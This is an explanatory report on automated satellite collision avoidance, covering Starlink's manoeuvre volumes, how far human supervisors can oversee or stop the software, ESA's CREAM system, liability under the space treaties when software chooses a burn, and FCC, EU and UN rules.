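For now, learned predictions look most useful before the decision to manoeuvre. A model could pick out conjunctions that are likely to become dangerous, so analysts can examine them sooner or request more tracking. Luna and colleagues report that NASA's collision-avoidance programme has explored machine learning mainly for this kind of filtering and advice. A false alarm uses up some of an analyst's time or a radar observation. If the model misses a dangerous conjunction, this does no harm as long as the fixed threshold still applies.

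## What can human supervisors still control?

People choose the threshold at which a satellite moves, but in a large fleet they cannot study every case to which the software applies it. Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres in the 182 days from December 2025 to May 2026, or about 1,138 a day. SpaceX could hire enough staff to spend ten minutes on each plan, which would fill about 24 eight-hour shifts a day. But ten minutes is too short to assess a plan properly, and a Starlink satellite in its working orbit typically fires its thrusters within five hours of settling its plan.

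NASA's analysts have worked at a much slower pace than Starlink's software, which now orders 32 manoeuvres in about 40 minutes. Johnson (2018), in *CARA Status and Upcoming Enhancements*, counts 32 high-interest events for seven Earth-observation missions between November 2017 and May 2018, a little more than one a week. One needed just a phone call or an email, nine led to a briefing or similar work, 19 went as far as screening a possible manoeuvre, and only three ended in action.

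In one of the three cases, NASA's Terra satellite moved away from a fragment of a Chinese satellite after the probability of collision (Pc) reached about 2 in 1,000. In the other two, the teams changed routine burns they had already planned. For one of these burns, by the Aqua satellite, the military's data gave a Pc of zero, while the operator's gave 1.4 in 1,000. An operator's forecast normally includes its own planned burn, which may explain the difference. Software that used only the military figure would have had no basis for changing the plan.

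The caseload has since grown. NASA now lists about 80 missions under the same programme, up from about 65 in 2018, and its data to February 2026 show a large increase in conjunctions since 2020. A typical satellite in low Earth orbit gets hundreds of alerts a week, of which about two need an analyst's attention, according to SatNews' *GMV is leading automated collision avoidance operations and coordination in Europe* (2022). At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 satellites would produce about 20,000 cases a week for analysts.

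### What people decide in advance

The most powerful setting supervisors control is the collision probability that triggers a manoeuvre. When SpaceX cut this threshold from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the number of manoeuvres roughly doubled, adding about 25,000 every six months.

People also set the preauthorised limits, which can restrict the size of a burn, keep satellites away from crewed stations, or set a deadline before an encounter for the software to change its plan. Newman and Hejduk's *Automating Maneuvers* describes another option in the screening service built for NASA's Starling experiment. An operator can submit several paths in order of preference, and the service accepts the highest-ranked one that causes no serious conjunction. The operator must then follow that path or submit a new one. People could rank the paths without having to approve the final choice.

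Human supervisors can still handle exceptions individually, as SpaceX's staff did in 2021 when they switched off avoidance on one satellite during the encounter with OneWeb. NASA goes further for the objects that worry it most. According to Newman, its system alerts an analyst when new tracking data arrives, and the analyst can recalculate the orbit by hand and issue a new conjunction data message (CDM) without waiting for the military's next run. NASA can do this because it has dedicated analysts and few satellites to protect.

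A large operator could give the same attention to a few cases, but software would have to choose them. If the software wrongly classed a dangerous conjunction as routine, no analyst would look at it.

Some of the most useful human work is done outside the software. *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (SatNews, 2026) reports that SpaceX considers unshared ephemerides the main collision hazard in low Earth orbit. Supervisors might get another operator to publish its plans by phoning it or negotiating an agreement, but not by changing a threshold in their own software.

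### Stopping the software

A supervisor who suspects a serious fault can switch automatic avoidance off. This is riskier than shutting down many other machines, because a satellite keeps moving at more than seven kilometres a second and still needs to avoid other objects. If Starlink's manoeuvres prevent about six collisions a year, which is probably too high an estimate, switching avoidance off for a day carries a collision risk of about 1.6 per cent. A full shutdown would be justified only if the fault were more dangerous than that. Switching avoidance off only on the affected satellites, or going back to an earlier version of the software, would usually be better.

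The CRASH Clock indicates that the danger would grow faster if the fault also stopped the routine burns that hold satellites in position. Sarah Thiele, who helped to develop the clock, says in The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers believe a satellite crash could happen in 5.5 days* that it shows "how reliant we are on errorless operations". She adds that it estimates only the time to the first collision and does not predict a runaway chain of collisions.

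Cancelling a single burn is less drastic, but stopping one partway may leave the satellite on a path that was never screened for collisions. The burn in SpaceX's sample file lasts about 16 minutes and raises the opposite side of the orbit by about a kilometre. Stopping it halfway would raise that side by only about half a kilometre.

### Checking decisions afterwards

Supervisors can review cases more easily after the event, when they no longer have to finish before a burn. SpaceX reported 22 outages in its latest six-month period, fewer than the 32 events that NASA's analysts handled in the six months to May 2018, so supervisors can investigate every outage. They also need to review apparently successful cases, including those in which the software decided not to move the satellite.

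Random checks find rare faults slowly. Suppose that one manoeuvre in 10,000 has a serious fault and reviewers examine 100 manoeuvres a day. They will find a faulty one about every 100 days, and in that time the fleet will have made about 11 faulty manoeuvres. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on suspicious cases, such as those with old tracking data or a sudden jump in collision probability, and to keep a smaller random sample for faults that nobody expected.

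Any review depends on good records. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an essay about military spacecraft, proposes a tamper-proof log of every decision a spacecraft makes on its own, which commanders would audit once they regain contact. Signal delay, which is part of the essay's explanation for the loss of human control, is a weak argument for satellites near the Earth, because a radio signal reaches geostationary orbit in about an eighth of a second, while analysis and approval take far longer. But the log would be useful for collision avoidance too. A log from Starlink-2305, for example, could show what its software decided as the satellite approached China's space station in October 2021.

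### How ESA's CREAM divides the work

ESA is developing a system that could reduce the number of cases people handle while keeping them in the process. It started the project, Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation (CREAM), in 2020, and the technology company GMV leads the work. The aim is to reduce operators' workload, false alerts and response times, according to ESA's *CREAM* (2025).

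Cerrada, Cabral and colleagues, in *Advancing Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, and Gugeanu (2026), in *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems*, describe the ground system, which works as follows:

1. A program called AutoCA collects CDMs, groups those about the same encounter, and applies the operator's thresholds.
2. It calculates the Pc with a conventional method. A machine-learning model trained on past CDMs can also predict how the secondary object's position and covariance will change in later messages.
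3. If the risk is too high, AutoCA designs one or more avoidance manoeuvres within limits set by the operator.
4. It checks that the proposed manoeuvre would actually remove the risk.
5. If the secondary object is a working satellite, a second program, AutoSTM, works out who is responsible for moving and helps the operators to negotiate. They may be able to take a disagreement to a mediation service.

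A person approves the recommended manoeuvre before the burn. Gugeanu describes AutoCA as a decision support tool, and ESA says it produces manoeuvres for the ground team to implement. But requiring approval is a choice about how to use the system. Cerrada and colleagues say links to existing mission-planning and control software would allow AutoCA to schedule and upload plans with very little human involvement. ESA (2022) also listed a wider range of autonomous decisions among the project's goals.

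A supervisor also has to judge the machine-learning model. SpaceWatch.GLOBAL's *AI Can Flag Orbital Risk. The Harder Task Is Trustworthy Collision Assessment* (2026) lists validated models as one condition for trusting collision assessments, along with reliable orbital data and coordination between operators. In CREAM, an analyst can at least compare the model's forecast with the conventional Pc.

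CREAM also has an on-board version, which calculates the satellite's path and those of nearby objects, assesses the risk, and plans both an avoidance burn and a return to the original orbit. It then checks the new path for further conjunctions. The process takes a few minutes and needs no contact with the ground, although controllers must regularly upload new catalogue data and settings. The satellite's computer is weak, so the on-board calculations are simpler than those on the ground.

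The satellite operators GMV surveyed insisted on a fast and reliable way to cancel a burn the software had planned. Ground stations cannot always provide this, because a satellite in low orbit is often out of their range. The design therefore includes a radio terminal that can relay commands through the Iridium satellites. Controllers could use the same link to send a late manoeuvre plan based on the newest tracking data.

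CREAM is still some way from controlling satellites in regular service. By August 2025 ESA had a working ground prototype and was preparing a wider pilot phase and flights of the software on other missions and on a dedicated small satellite. Cerrada and colleagues had completed only the first design study for that satellite and proposed a launch in 2028. In most of its experiments, the satellite would calculate a manoeuvre without carrying it out, and the coordination tests would simulate the other satellite.

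In July 2026, Gugeanu still described shadow operations as a future step. In shadow operations, the software works on cases alongside the normal process but does not control the satellite. ESA could then compare the software's recommendations with human teams' decisions. It needs this evidence before removing the approval step.

### Would a person notice a bad plan?

A veto works only if someone recognises a bad plan. If one Starlink plan in 10,000 were harmful, a team that checked them all would see a harmful one about once every nine days. After a few weeks, the team could easily start approving plans out of habit.

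Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation in a laboratory experiment published in 1993. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They missed many more of the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They did well when monitoring was their only task. Trained satellite analysts may do better than these volunteers, but the result is a reason not to give the job of approving maneuvers to someone busy with other work. An operator could also include plans it knows are bad to test whether reviewers catch them.

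Manual collision avoidance fails in other ways. In 2019 a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its operator, who had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, from seeing the later warnings about Aeolus. In 2009 the collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 had looked practically impossible because the forecasts left out a routine position-keeping burn by Iridium 33. Having a person approve the final plan would not have helped in either case unless that person had the missing information. These cases don't show whether people or software fail more often, because nobody counts missed messages across the industry the way SpaceX counts outages.

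### Is a high Pc permission to move?

Oktenli objects to the way software can acquire the authority to make manoeuvres, not to the large number that Starlink makes. The software receives a conjunction data message, calculates the probability of collision, compares it with a threshold and plans a burn. Each step is reasonable, but if the burn then follows automatically, the estimate has in effect become a command. The people who set the threshold may have thought they were only choosing a level of risk, and not realised they were also allowing the software to move the satellite. At ESA, by contrast, a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 typically leads several teams to start preparing a manoeuvre, and the command comes later.

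Oktenli would separate three layers:

- The evidence layer estimates where the objects will be and how uncertain this is.
- The decision layer compares the possible responses, including their timing, their cost and the risk that would remain.
- The authority layer determines which manoeuvres the software may start, under what conditions, and who can veto them or withdraw the permission.

He would let software make small, reversible position corrections within preauthorised limits. Larger moves, burns near protected regions and cases in which the other operator's intentions are unclear would need better evidence, coordination or a person's approval. He does not want a person to approve every burn, which he thinks could itself be dangerous in a large fleet.

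SpaceX has told regulators and other operators that Starlink satellites maneuver when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds a certain threshold. That threshold looks like a deliberate grant of authority, so Starlink is not the clearest example of the problem. SpaceX has not published whether the satellites' authority changes when the data are poor.

Oktenli argues that the software should be allowed to do less when tracking data is old, the covariance is unreliable, models disagree or communication fails. But when an encounter is close, doing nothing can be more dangerous than acting.

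Take a conjunction one hour before closest approach, with a hard-body radius of 10 metres and a piece of debris that should pass 200 metres below the satellite. The last tracking is several days old, so the combined uncertainty σ is 1,000 metres. The small-disc approximation gives these values:

| Response | Predicted miss distance | Pc, in chances per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 200 m | 0.49 |
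| Climb by 1 km | 1,200 m | 0.24 |
| Climb by 3 km | 3,200 m | 0.003 |

With thrusters like those in SpaceX's sample file, the three-kilometre climb would need about 50 minutes of thrust, too long for it to take full effect before the encounter. The one-kilometre climb would need 16 minutes, centred on a point half an orbit before the encounter. The satellite would have to start that burn about 56 minutes ahead, so a supervisor would have four minutes to decide. New tracking is unlikely to arrive in that time.

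Waiting is therefore about twice as dangerous as climbing, if the climb creates no other conjunction. But this advantage is only an average. If the debris is a kilometre above its predicted position, the climb could take the satellite into its path. Newman and Hejduk warn that acting on poor data can make a close approach riskier.

Oktenli argues that software can still act when its authority is reduced. It may keep monitoring, request observations, prepare options, or carry out the safest response that people have already authorised for cases where the data are poor. It should not gain authority merely because time is running out.

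This works if the operator has chosen such a response beforehand and has a suitable trigger for it. A Pc threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not trigger the response in the example, because dilution keeps the Pc at half that value. The maximum Pc, which allows for dilution, would be a better trigger because it is about 9 in 10,000 here. The operator could authorise a one-kilometre climb whenever the tracking is too old and the maximum Pc is above 1 in 10,000, provided the new path is clear. The software would still act alone, but under a rule that people had written for this situation.

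There is little evidence yet on how well such a scheme works. Oktenli's website hosts the code for a related project, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), which adjusts a machine's authority according to how much it can trust its sensors. The project included 350 simulations of a ground rover with various faults. These leave out the hardest part of the problem, because a rover can usually stop while it waits for instructions but a satellite cannot.

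A solar storm would be a much harder test, because the data get worse for every satellite at once. If only a tenth of Starlink's usual manoeuvres needed approval, staff would receive a request about every 13 minutes, and a severe storm could raise both the share needing approval and the total number of manoeuvres. Preauthorised responses would avoid these requests. But if two satellites on course to meet both followed the same instruction to climb, they could end up as close as before.

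## Who is liable when software chooses the manoeuvre?

Suppose a satellite climbs to avoid debris, as its preauthorised limits allow, and hits another satellite. Nobody approved the manoeuvre itself, but under international law the claim for compensation goes to a government, even if a private company operates the satellite.

### What the treaties require

The main treaty is the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. This is unusual, because states generally aren't responsible for what private companies do. The International Institute of Space Law's *Final Report of the Working Group on Legal Aspects of AI in Space* (2025) concludes that running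 a satellite's collision-avoidance system counts as a national activity, just as running the satellite does. On that reading, the United States is responsible for Starlink's avoidance software as well as for the satellites.

Article VII deals with liability, the duty to pay for damage. It applies to every "launching state", meaning any state that launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. One satellite can therefore have several launching states.

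Article VII doesn't mention fault, as the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law's *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out. The fault requirement comes from a second treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), which opened for signature in 1972. If a satellite causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay regardless of fault. If it damages another state's satellite in orbit, Article III of the convention makes the launching state liable only if the damage was its own fault or the fault of people it is responsible for.

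Companies cannot bring a claim under the Liability Convention themselves. After the 2009 collision, Iridium would have had to ask the US government to take up its case, according to *When Satellites Collide* (2009), a note by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. A company can sue in the other state's courts instead, but its government cannot then claim compensation for the same damage under the Convention.

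The procedure could take three and a half years from the date of the collision. A state has one year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If the states have not settled after another year of negotiation, either can demand a three-member Claims Commission, which may take six months to set up and a year to decide. The commission's decision is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound by it.

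The Liability Convention covers death, injury and lost or damaged property, so an operator that only uses up some propellant in a near miss has no obvious claim. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty applies before any damage occurs, and requires states to act with "due regard" to the interests of other states. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals could cause harmful interference, it must consult the others before going ahead.

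### What the 2009 collision left open

No state has yet won or lost a claim under the fault rule. The Convention's only precedent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *From Orbit to Courtroom*, is Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. That damage was on the ground, where a state is liable regardless of fault. Even then, according to *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind* (von der Dunk, 2010), the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars as a voluntary settlement, in a document that did not mention the Convention.

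LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability* confirms that no state pursued a claim over the collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, which had looked like the first real test of liability. Russia blamed Iridium for not moving its satellite and said it had no legal duty to dispose of its own dead one. Iridium replied that it had no duty to move even if it had known of the danger. The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* reports that neither side had enough evidence to prove fault.

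Von der Dunk argues that fault requires a choice between courses of action, and enough knowledge to choose well. Cosmos 2251 had been out of control since about 1995, so Russia could not have moved it. Iridium could have moved its satellite if someone had warned it. Taken literally, the rule suggests that the owner of the working satellite was at fault, which von der Dunk finds unsatisfactory. But Iridium had little useful information, because public data predicted a miss of 584 metres with a possible error of several kilometres.

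A further obstacle, separate from fault, was that Russia was arguably a launching state of both satellites, because a Russian rocket had launched Iridium 33 from Baikonur in Kazakhstan. Von der Dunk concludes that the Convention would then not apply. The same problem could arise today whenever a company buys a launch abroad. If the object that passed STARLINK-6079 in December 2025 was the Emirati satellite UAE-813, for example, China was one of its launching states.

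The deadline for a claim between the United States and Russia passed in February 2010, but fault could still matter if a fragment hits a third state's satellite. Article IV makes the first two states jointly liable for that damage if either was at fault for the original collision, regardless of which satellite the fragment came from. The two states then share the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish their shares.

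The practical consequences were clearer than the legal ones. The US military now warns the operators of all working satellites, so an operator today would find it much harder than Iridium did to argue that it had no warning. Expectations about dead satellites had begun to change before the collision. By 2007 space agencies had agreed voluntary guidelines on removing old satellites from busy orbits, though too late to apply to Cosmos 2251. In *Collision Course*, Mejia-Kaiser (2009) therefore describes the standard of care for debris as evolving.

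### A collision after a valid warning

In a hypothetical case, satellites A and B belong to companies in different countries and have no launching state in common. A's software receives a valid conjunction data message that gives a 2 in a million chance of hitting a fragment. This is above the threshold of 3 in 10 million that A's operator set eight months earlier, so the software plans a one-kilometre climb. B's published ephemeris shows that B will pass two kilometres above A after the climb, with a stated uncertainty of 50 metres. But B's operator left a recent burn out of the file, and B is two kilometres lower than the file shows. A climbs into B's path, and the collision destroys both satellites.

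The Convention does not define fault. In *Whose Fault Is It?*, Chatzipanagiotis (2020) proposes deriving the standard of care from the duty of due regard, codes of conduct, national laws, technical standards and reasonable industry practice. B's operator does badly by this standard. Under NASA's handbook, for example, operators should quickly replace an ephemeris that a burn has made wrong. The handbook doesn't bind a foreign company, but it is evidence of what a careful operator does.

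The case against A's operator is harder. Its satellite made the burn that led to the collision, but Kerr, in *Liability for space debris collisions and the Kessler Syndrome (part 1)*, stresses that causing the damage is not enough for liability under Article III. As a minimum test, Chatzipanagiotis suggests that there is fault if a reasonable human operating a conventional satellite would most likely have avoided the damage. A person with the same warning and file would probably have approved the climb.

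B's government could answer that no careful operator relies on a single file. SpaceX has already reported faulty ephemerides to regulators, so the error was foreseeable. If radar tracking had already shown B's real position, a simple check would have caught the error, because the tracked position would have differed from the file by 40 times the stated uncertainty. This argument fails if no such tracking existed.

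The relevant decision could be the choice of threshold. At NASA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, A would have stayed on course and passed a kilometre below B, and the fragment would almost certainly have missed. The choice of threshold therefore contributed to the collision, but it is a weak basis for finding fault, because a low threshold is a cautious response to debris and nobody could have foreseen this encounter when setting it.

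Choices made months earlier can still count towards fault. Chatzipanagiotis bases fault on what people did or failed to do in launching and operating the satellite, and on A's side those earlier choices are the only human ones. The decision to trust ephemerides without checking them looks more important than the threshold. Keeping that rule after bad ephemeris files had caused several close approaches could be worse than adopting it.

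If both operators were at fault, the value of the satellites could matter more than the shares of blame. The Convention's rule for dividing the cost covers only damage to third states, but a Claims Commission could probably divide the cost here too, since compensation has to follow "justice and equity". If it put 80 per cent of the fault on B's operator, and A was worth $1 million and B $100 million, B's launching state would owe $0.8 million and A's would owe $20 million.

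The claimant has to prove fault, which would be easier for A's government than for B's. A's government can point to B's file, which other operators have also received, but B's government needs A's internal records to show what data the software used, which paths it rejected and whether it checked B's position. The Convention does not oblige an operator to keep or hand over such records. After three and a half years, A's operator might no longer have the version of the software that chose the burn.

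### If a neural network chose the burn

Now suppose that A could have avoided the fragment by climbing or descending, and that descending would also have kept A clear of B. A neural network chose to climb, and its engineers cannot explain why.

Some lawyers think the fault rule fails in a case like this. Taylor Wessing's *AI in Orbit* describes a "near-total erosion" of fault, partly because nobody may be able to explain the network's decision. Li (2024), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, warns that a state could escape liability by arguing that it breached no standard of care when the system acted on its own.

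The missing explanation matters less here than these warnings imply. According to B's file, both directions were safe, so a person would have had no reason to prefer the descent, and the result under the minimum test is unchanged. If the file had shown B in the way of the climb, choosing to climb would have been unreasonable whether or not anyone could explain it. In either case, an investigator can examine the training data, the tests, and whether conventional software checked the new path. Chatzipanagiotis lists such matters among the possible sources of fault.

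Causation is the harder problem. If the software follows a fixed rule, an expert can change one setting, run the case again and see whether the satellite still climbs. An expert can usually reproduce a neural network's choice from the saved data, but would struggle to show that better training or testing would have changed it. Chatzipanagiotis adds that the damage may not have been foreseeable if the system learned its behaviour by itself. He accepts that some victims would get nothing under Article III.

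Li proposes new standards of care that become stricter as human control decreases. These would give a tribunal a standard for judging an operator's conduct, but the level of human control is only part of the problem. Starlink's fixed threshold and a neural network could both move a satellite without human approval, so the same standard would apply to both, although the fixed threshold is much easier to examine.

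Li would also extend the definition of a launching state to private companies and to the states that control the AI. In the International Institute of Space Law's group, one member argues that the software developer's state could be responsible under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, because it may be the only state able to supervise updates. Others would hold the state that operates the satellite responsible. Their view fits the treaty better, since Article VIII leaves jurisdiction and control with the state that registered the satellite. The operator also decides whether to install an update and how much autonomy to give the software.

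### Ormsbee's case for new rules

Matthew Ormsbee, who directs space law at the US Air Force Academy, argues in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (2025) that the duty to consult no longer works. He says the treaty's drafters assumed there would be time to talk, but automated systems make "split-second decisions". He adds that the idea of harmful interference does not account for networks of automated systems that affect one another. Disagreements between powerful countries have also prevented new rules on who is responsible when such systems interact.

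He wants the United States to act first, although he thinks lasting change needs a UN agreement. Operators would have to disclose how much they rely on automation, and their systems would consult each other directly. A new definition of harmful interference would include cumulative effects. If an operator's automated system caused a collision, the operator's state would also pay for later damage from the debris. A "reasonable person" standard would help decide who is responsible for an automated decision.

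Ormsbee uses "AI" loosely. He writes that ESA uses machine learning to predict collisions and adjust orbits automatically, but ESA's CREAM system was still a prototype in 2025 and left people to approve manoeuvres. His opening example is the 2021 encounter between Starlink and OneWeb satellites, in which Starlink's software followed a fixed threshold and people at the two companies settled the matter by phone and email. His argument is about automation and would be just as strong if no satellite used machine learning.

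Starlink's software usually leaves a few hours between plan and burn, so "split-second" is wrong too. That is too little time for diplomats but enough for two operators, or their computers, to exchange plans. The duty to consult under Article IX falls only on states, although Ormsbee also writes that it binds companies.

Governments could consult each other about the rule for manoeuvring instead of about each burn. Article IX refers to a planned "activity or experiment", which fits a constellation better than a single avoidance burn. A state could explain its operators' thresholds and planning times before the satellites fly. Such an explanation might have answered China's complaint in 2021 that it did not know Starlink's manoeuvre strategy, and China could also have requested the consultation. Consultation would not have saved satellites A and B, because neither government had reason to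 expect interference between them.

The strongest reply to Ormsbee is that Article VI already settles much of the question of responsibility. Chatzipanagiotis treats software as a component of the satellite and attributes the operator's conduct to the state, so the use of AI "does not change anything in this regard". The institute's report includes the similar view that an AI malfunction is legally just another software fault. Part of Ormsbee's proposal on debris is also already law, because Article IV covers later damage to third states, although a claimant must still prove fault.

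His call for a clearer standard of conduct is more persuasive. The law firm CMS notes that the Outer Space Treaty has no right-of-way rules. A rule on which satellite must move, or on how to check another operator's ephemeris, would give a tribunal something definite to apply. Ormsbee's "reasonable person" would help less because, as Chatzipanagiotis warns, a human standard may be too low where software can outperform people. Chatzipanagiotis considers amending the treaties unrealistic and recommends non-binding rules and technical standards, which could still serve as evidence of fault.

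### Insurance

Until such standards exist, Chatzipanagiotis expects insurance to fill many of the gaps, especially first-party cover, which pays an operator for the loss of its own satellite. A's and B's operators could then recover their losses without first proving who was at fault. Wiggin and Dana also expected an insurer to be involved in most commercial collisions. Neither source documents how insurers treat a burn that no person approved, including whether they charge more for it or exclude it from cover.

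## What do regulators require, and what has been proposed?

A tribunal looking for a standard of conduct would probably start with the rules operators must follow to keep their licences. In the United States, many of these come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), because a commercial satellite needs a radio licence. The FCC's collision-avoidance rules mostly cover what operators must report and share. Operators decide when a satellite should move and whether a person must approve the manoeuvre.

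### What Starlink's licences require

SpaceX offered to report regularly on the state of its satellites. The FCC wrote this commitment into its April 2021 order for the first generation of Starlink and its December 2022 order for the second. Without the reports, outsiders would know much less about how often Starlink satellites manoeuvre.

The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026), which doubled the authorised number of SpaceX's second-generation satellites to 15,000, sets the current reporting requirements for them. Every six months, SpaceX must report how many conjunctions it identified, how many led to a manoeuvre or to coordination with another operator, and what difficulties it had. It must also list the satellites that it took out of service, that re-entered the atmosphere, or that lost the ability to manoeuvre.

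For the question on outages, SpaceX is to identify "any collision avoidance system outages or unavailability", whether they affect the whole system or a single satellite. Outages include any anomaly that leaves a satellite "not achieving targeted risk mitigation via maneuver".

The word "targeted" matters because each operator sets its own target. Suppose a warning gives a probability of collision (Pc) of 1 in 100,000 but arrives too late for a manoeuvre. This is an outage for SpaceX, whose satellites are supposed to manoeuvre at 3 in 10 million. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would not have planned to manoeuvre, so it has nothing to report. If both operators answered the same question, the more cautious one could look less reliable.

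The question also does not cover some bad decisions. If a covariance is wrong and the calculated Pc stays below the threshold, the satellite stays on course, as its rule requires. This would count as an outage only if a later review found the error and SpaceX chose to call it an anomaly.

The licence limits dead satellites but not outages. SpaceX estimates how many years each failed second-generation satellite will remain in orbit. If these estimates add up to more than 100 years, SpaceX must stop deploying satellites until the FCC approves a new plan for limiting debris. In July 2026, SpaceX reported a total of 0.81 years, all from one satellite, so it would take more than 120 similar failures to reach the limit. For the first generation, three satellite failures within a year only trigger an additional report.

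The half-yearly reports still influence the FCC's decisions. When the FCC approved the extra 7,500 satellites in January 2026, it said it had evaluated how the existing ones performed in orbit, and it cited six of SpaceX's reports. It acknowledged that the upgraded satellites had not yet flown, and put off a decision on another 14,988. SpaceX therefore has a reason to report good results.

### The FCC's new rules for other operators

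SpaceQ's *FCC overhauls orbital licensing with new Part 100 framework* (2026) reports that the FCC voted unanimously on 22 July 2026 to replace its satellite rules, mainly to issue licences faster. Under what the FCC calls a "default to yes" approach, staff will presume an application is acceptable if the applicant certifies that it follows the rules, and will concentrate on the exceptions. The old rules remain in force until the new ones, known as Part 100, take effect.

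The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the order that adopts Part 100, also extends some safety duties to operators in general. Many of its more specific provisions are only recommendations:

| Subject | Required | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Planned paths | Send ephemerides to a tracking service in good time | Update them every 8 hours below 2,000 km and every 24 hours above |
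| Sharing | – | Let other operators see ephemerides, covariances and contact details |
| New satellites | – | Register before launch and send ephemerides within 8 hours of deployment |
| Contact | Name a contact for collision avoidance | – |
| Reports | Report every six months on conjunctions, satellite reliability and re-entries | Tell the tracking service about avoidance outages and satellites that cannot manoeuvre |
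| Warnings | Take all possible steps to assess and reduce the risk | – |

The duty to report every six months applies to satellites outside geostationary orbit.

The list of requirements may grow. The FCC has told its Space Bureau to decide which tracking services qualify, what operators must send them and how often. Until then, an operator could apparently comply by sending files that contain no covariance, although other operators need one to calculate the probability of collision (Pc).

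The FCC found that no operator outright opposed a duty to share ephemerides, but they disagreed about how often to do so. NASA recommended at least three times a day for satellites at or below 500 kilometres, and SpaceX proposed a similar rule with the boundary at 750 kilometres. Manifest Space, another commenter, wanted updates every second below 4,000 kilometres, which the FCC thought would be too difficult for some satellites.

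NASA and several companies, including SpaceX, asked the FCC to require operators to provide a collision-avoidance contact who could be reached at any hour. The FCC agreed to require a contact, but gave operators ten days to report a change. It had proposed 48 hours, and operators objected that the deadline could fall on a weekend or holiday. The Aeolus encounter of 2019 and the OneWeb encounter of 2021 each lasted less than ten days, so an operator could leave an outdated phone number on file throughout a similar encounter without breaking the rule.

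The FCC order comes closest to regulating the decision to maneuver where it directly requires operators to respond to collision warnings. Previously, operators had to promise in their applications that they would respond. But the FCC does not set a collision probability at which they must act, so a team that moves a satellite at 1 in 10,000 and software that moves one at 3 in 10 million could both claim to comply.

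If two working satellites approach each other, both operators must try to reduce the risk of collision. The old rule suggested contacting the other operator and sharing ephemerides, but did not specify which satellite should move. Two automated systems could therefore both move their satellites to comply, and the manoeuvres could cancel each other out.

The FCC has also tentatively concluded that every satellite system it licenses should have a control point in the United States. It argues that this would help operators contact each other and respond to hazards quickly, and has asked for comments on the cost and on whether another company could run the control point. A control point would help only if its staff had the authority and the means to stop an automated manoeuvre, and locating it in the United States does not guarantee that they would have either.

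### Who is outside these rules?

The FCC does not license satellites owned by the US Defense Department, according to Breaking Defense's *FCC approves satellite spectrum license streamlining* (2026), but companies that sell satellite services to the military need a licence. Foreign operators must follow the rules if they want to serve the American market. Canadian companies that serve it, for example, will have to share data, according to SpaceQ.

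An operator with no American licence or customers has no such duty. Five of the ten objects that caused Starlink the most manoeuvres in the latest report are Chinese satellites, and they account for 7,037 of the 13,541 manoeuvres caused by those ten objects. The FCC cannot make their operators share good ephemerides. That would take a rule from China's own authorities or an agreement with the operators.

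SpaceX also complains about companies that license their satellites abroad and claim American rules don't bind them, but still want to sell services in the United States. It wants the same public reports from them. SpaceX had earlier challenged a rule that lets foreign operators meet the FCC's debris requirements by showing that their own national authority directly oversees them. The FCC kept the rule, according to the trade website New Space Economy.

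### The US Traffic Coordination System for Space

The Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) warns operators of conjunctions but has no power to order a manoeuvre. Space Policy Directive-3, which President Trump signed in 2018, made the Commerce Department responsible for providing this service to civil and commercial operators, which had relied on the military for it. TraCSS screens the ephemerides that operators submit and returns conjunction data messages (CDMs). Operators decide how to respond and whether to use automation.

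In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to end TraCSS, arguing that private companies could do the work. Industry groups urged Congress to keep funding it because they thought losing it would increase risks and costs for American operators. TraCSS survived, and in August 2026, according to Oktenli, it had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites.

SpaceX must be one of these users, because all other operators together have only about 6,000 working satellites. If the total includes all of Starlink's more than 10,000 satellites, the other 69 users have at most about 1,300. TraCSS would then cover 70 per cent of all working satellites but only about a fifth of those outside Starlink. SpaceX already publishes its satellites' paths, so how much TraCSS helps prevent collisions depends more on how many of the remaining operators join.

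The FCC's new rules could encourage operators to join TraCSS. If the Space Bureau accepts TraCSS as a tracking service, an operator could meet its duty to submit ephemerides by joining. The FCC has chosen not to name a single service that everyone must use.

### Europe, the United Nations and technical standards

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU must agree on a text before it can become law. As an EU regulation, it would then bind operators directly. The Commission's draft would apply from 2030 and would cover foreign companies that serve European customers.

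The proposed EU Space Act would require spacecraft operators to subscribe to a collision-avoidance service, whether people or software make their decisions. This would give European authorities some influence over large American constellations, which is one reason the proposal has met opposition. In November 2025 the US State Department objected that it would place unacceptable burdens on American companies.

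The United Nations has the widest reach but only voluntary rules. In 2019 its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted 21 guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities. Under these guidelines, states should share contact details, improve the accuracy of orbital data, and have conjunctions assessed during every phase of controlled flight. The guidelines do not cover how much of the decision an operator may leave to software.

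China, Russia and the United States all belong to the committee, which works by consensus. The guidelines therefore give a shared standard to governments whose operators the FCC cannot regulate. However, the committee cannot penalize operators that ignore them.

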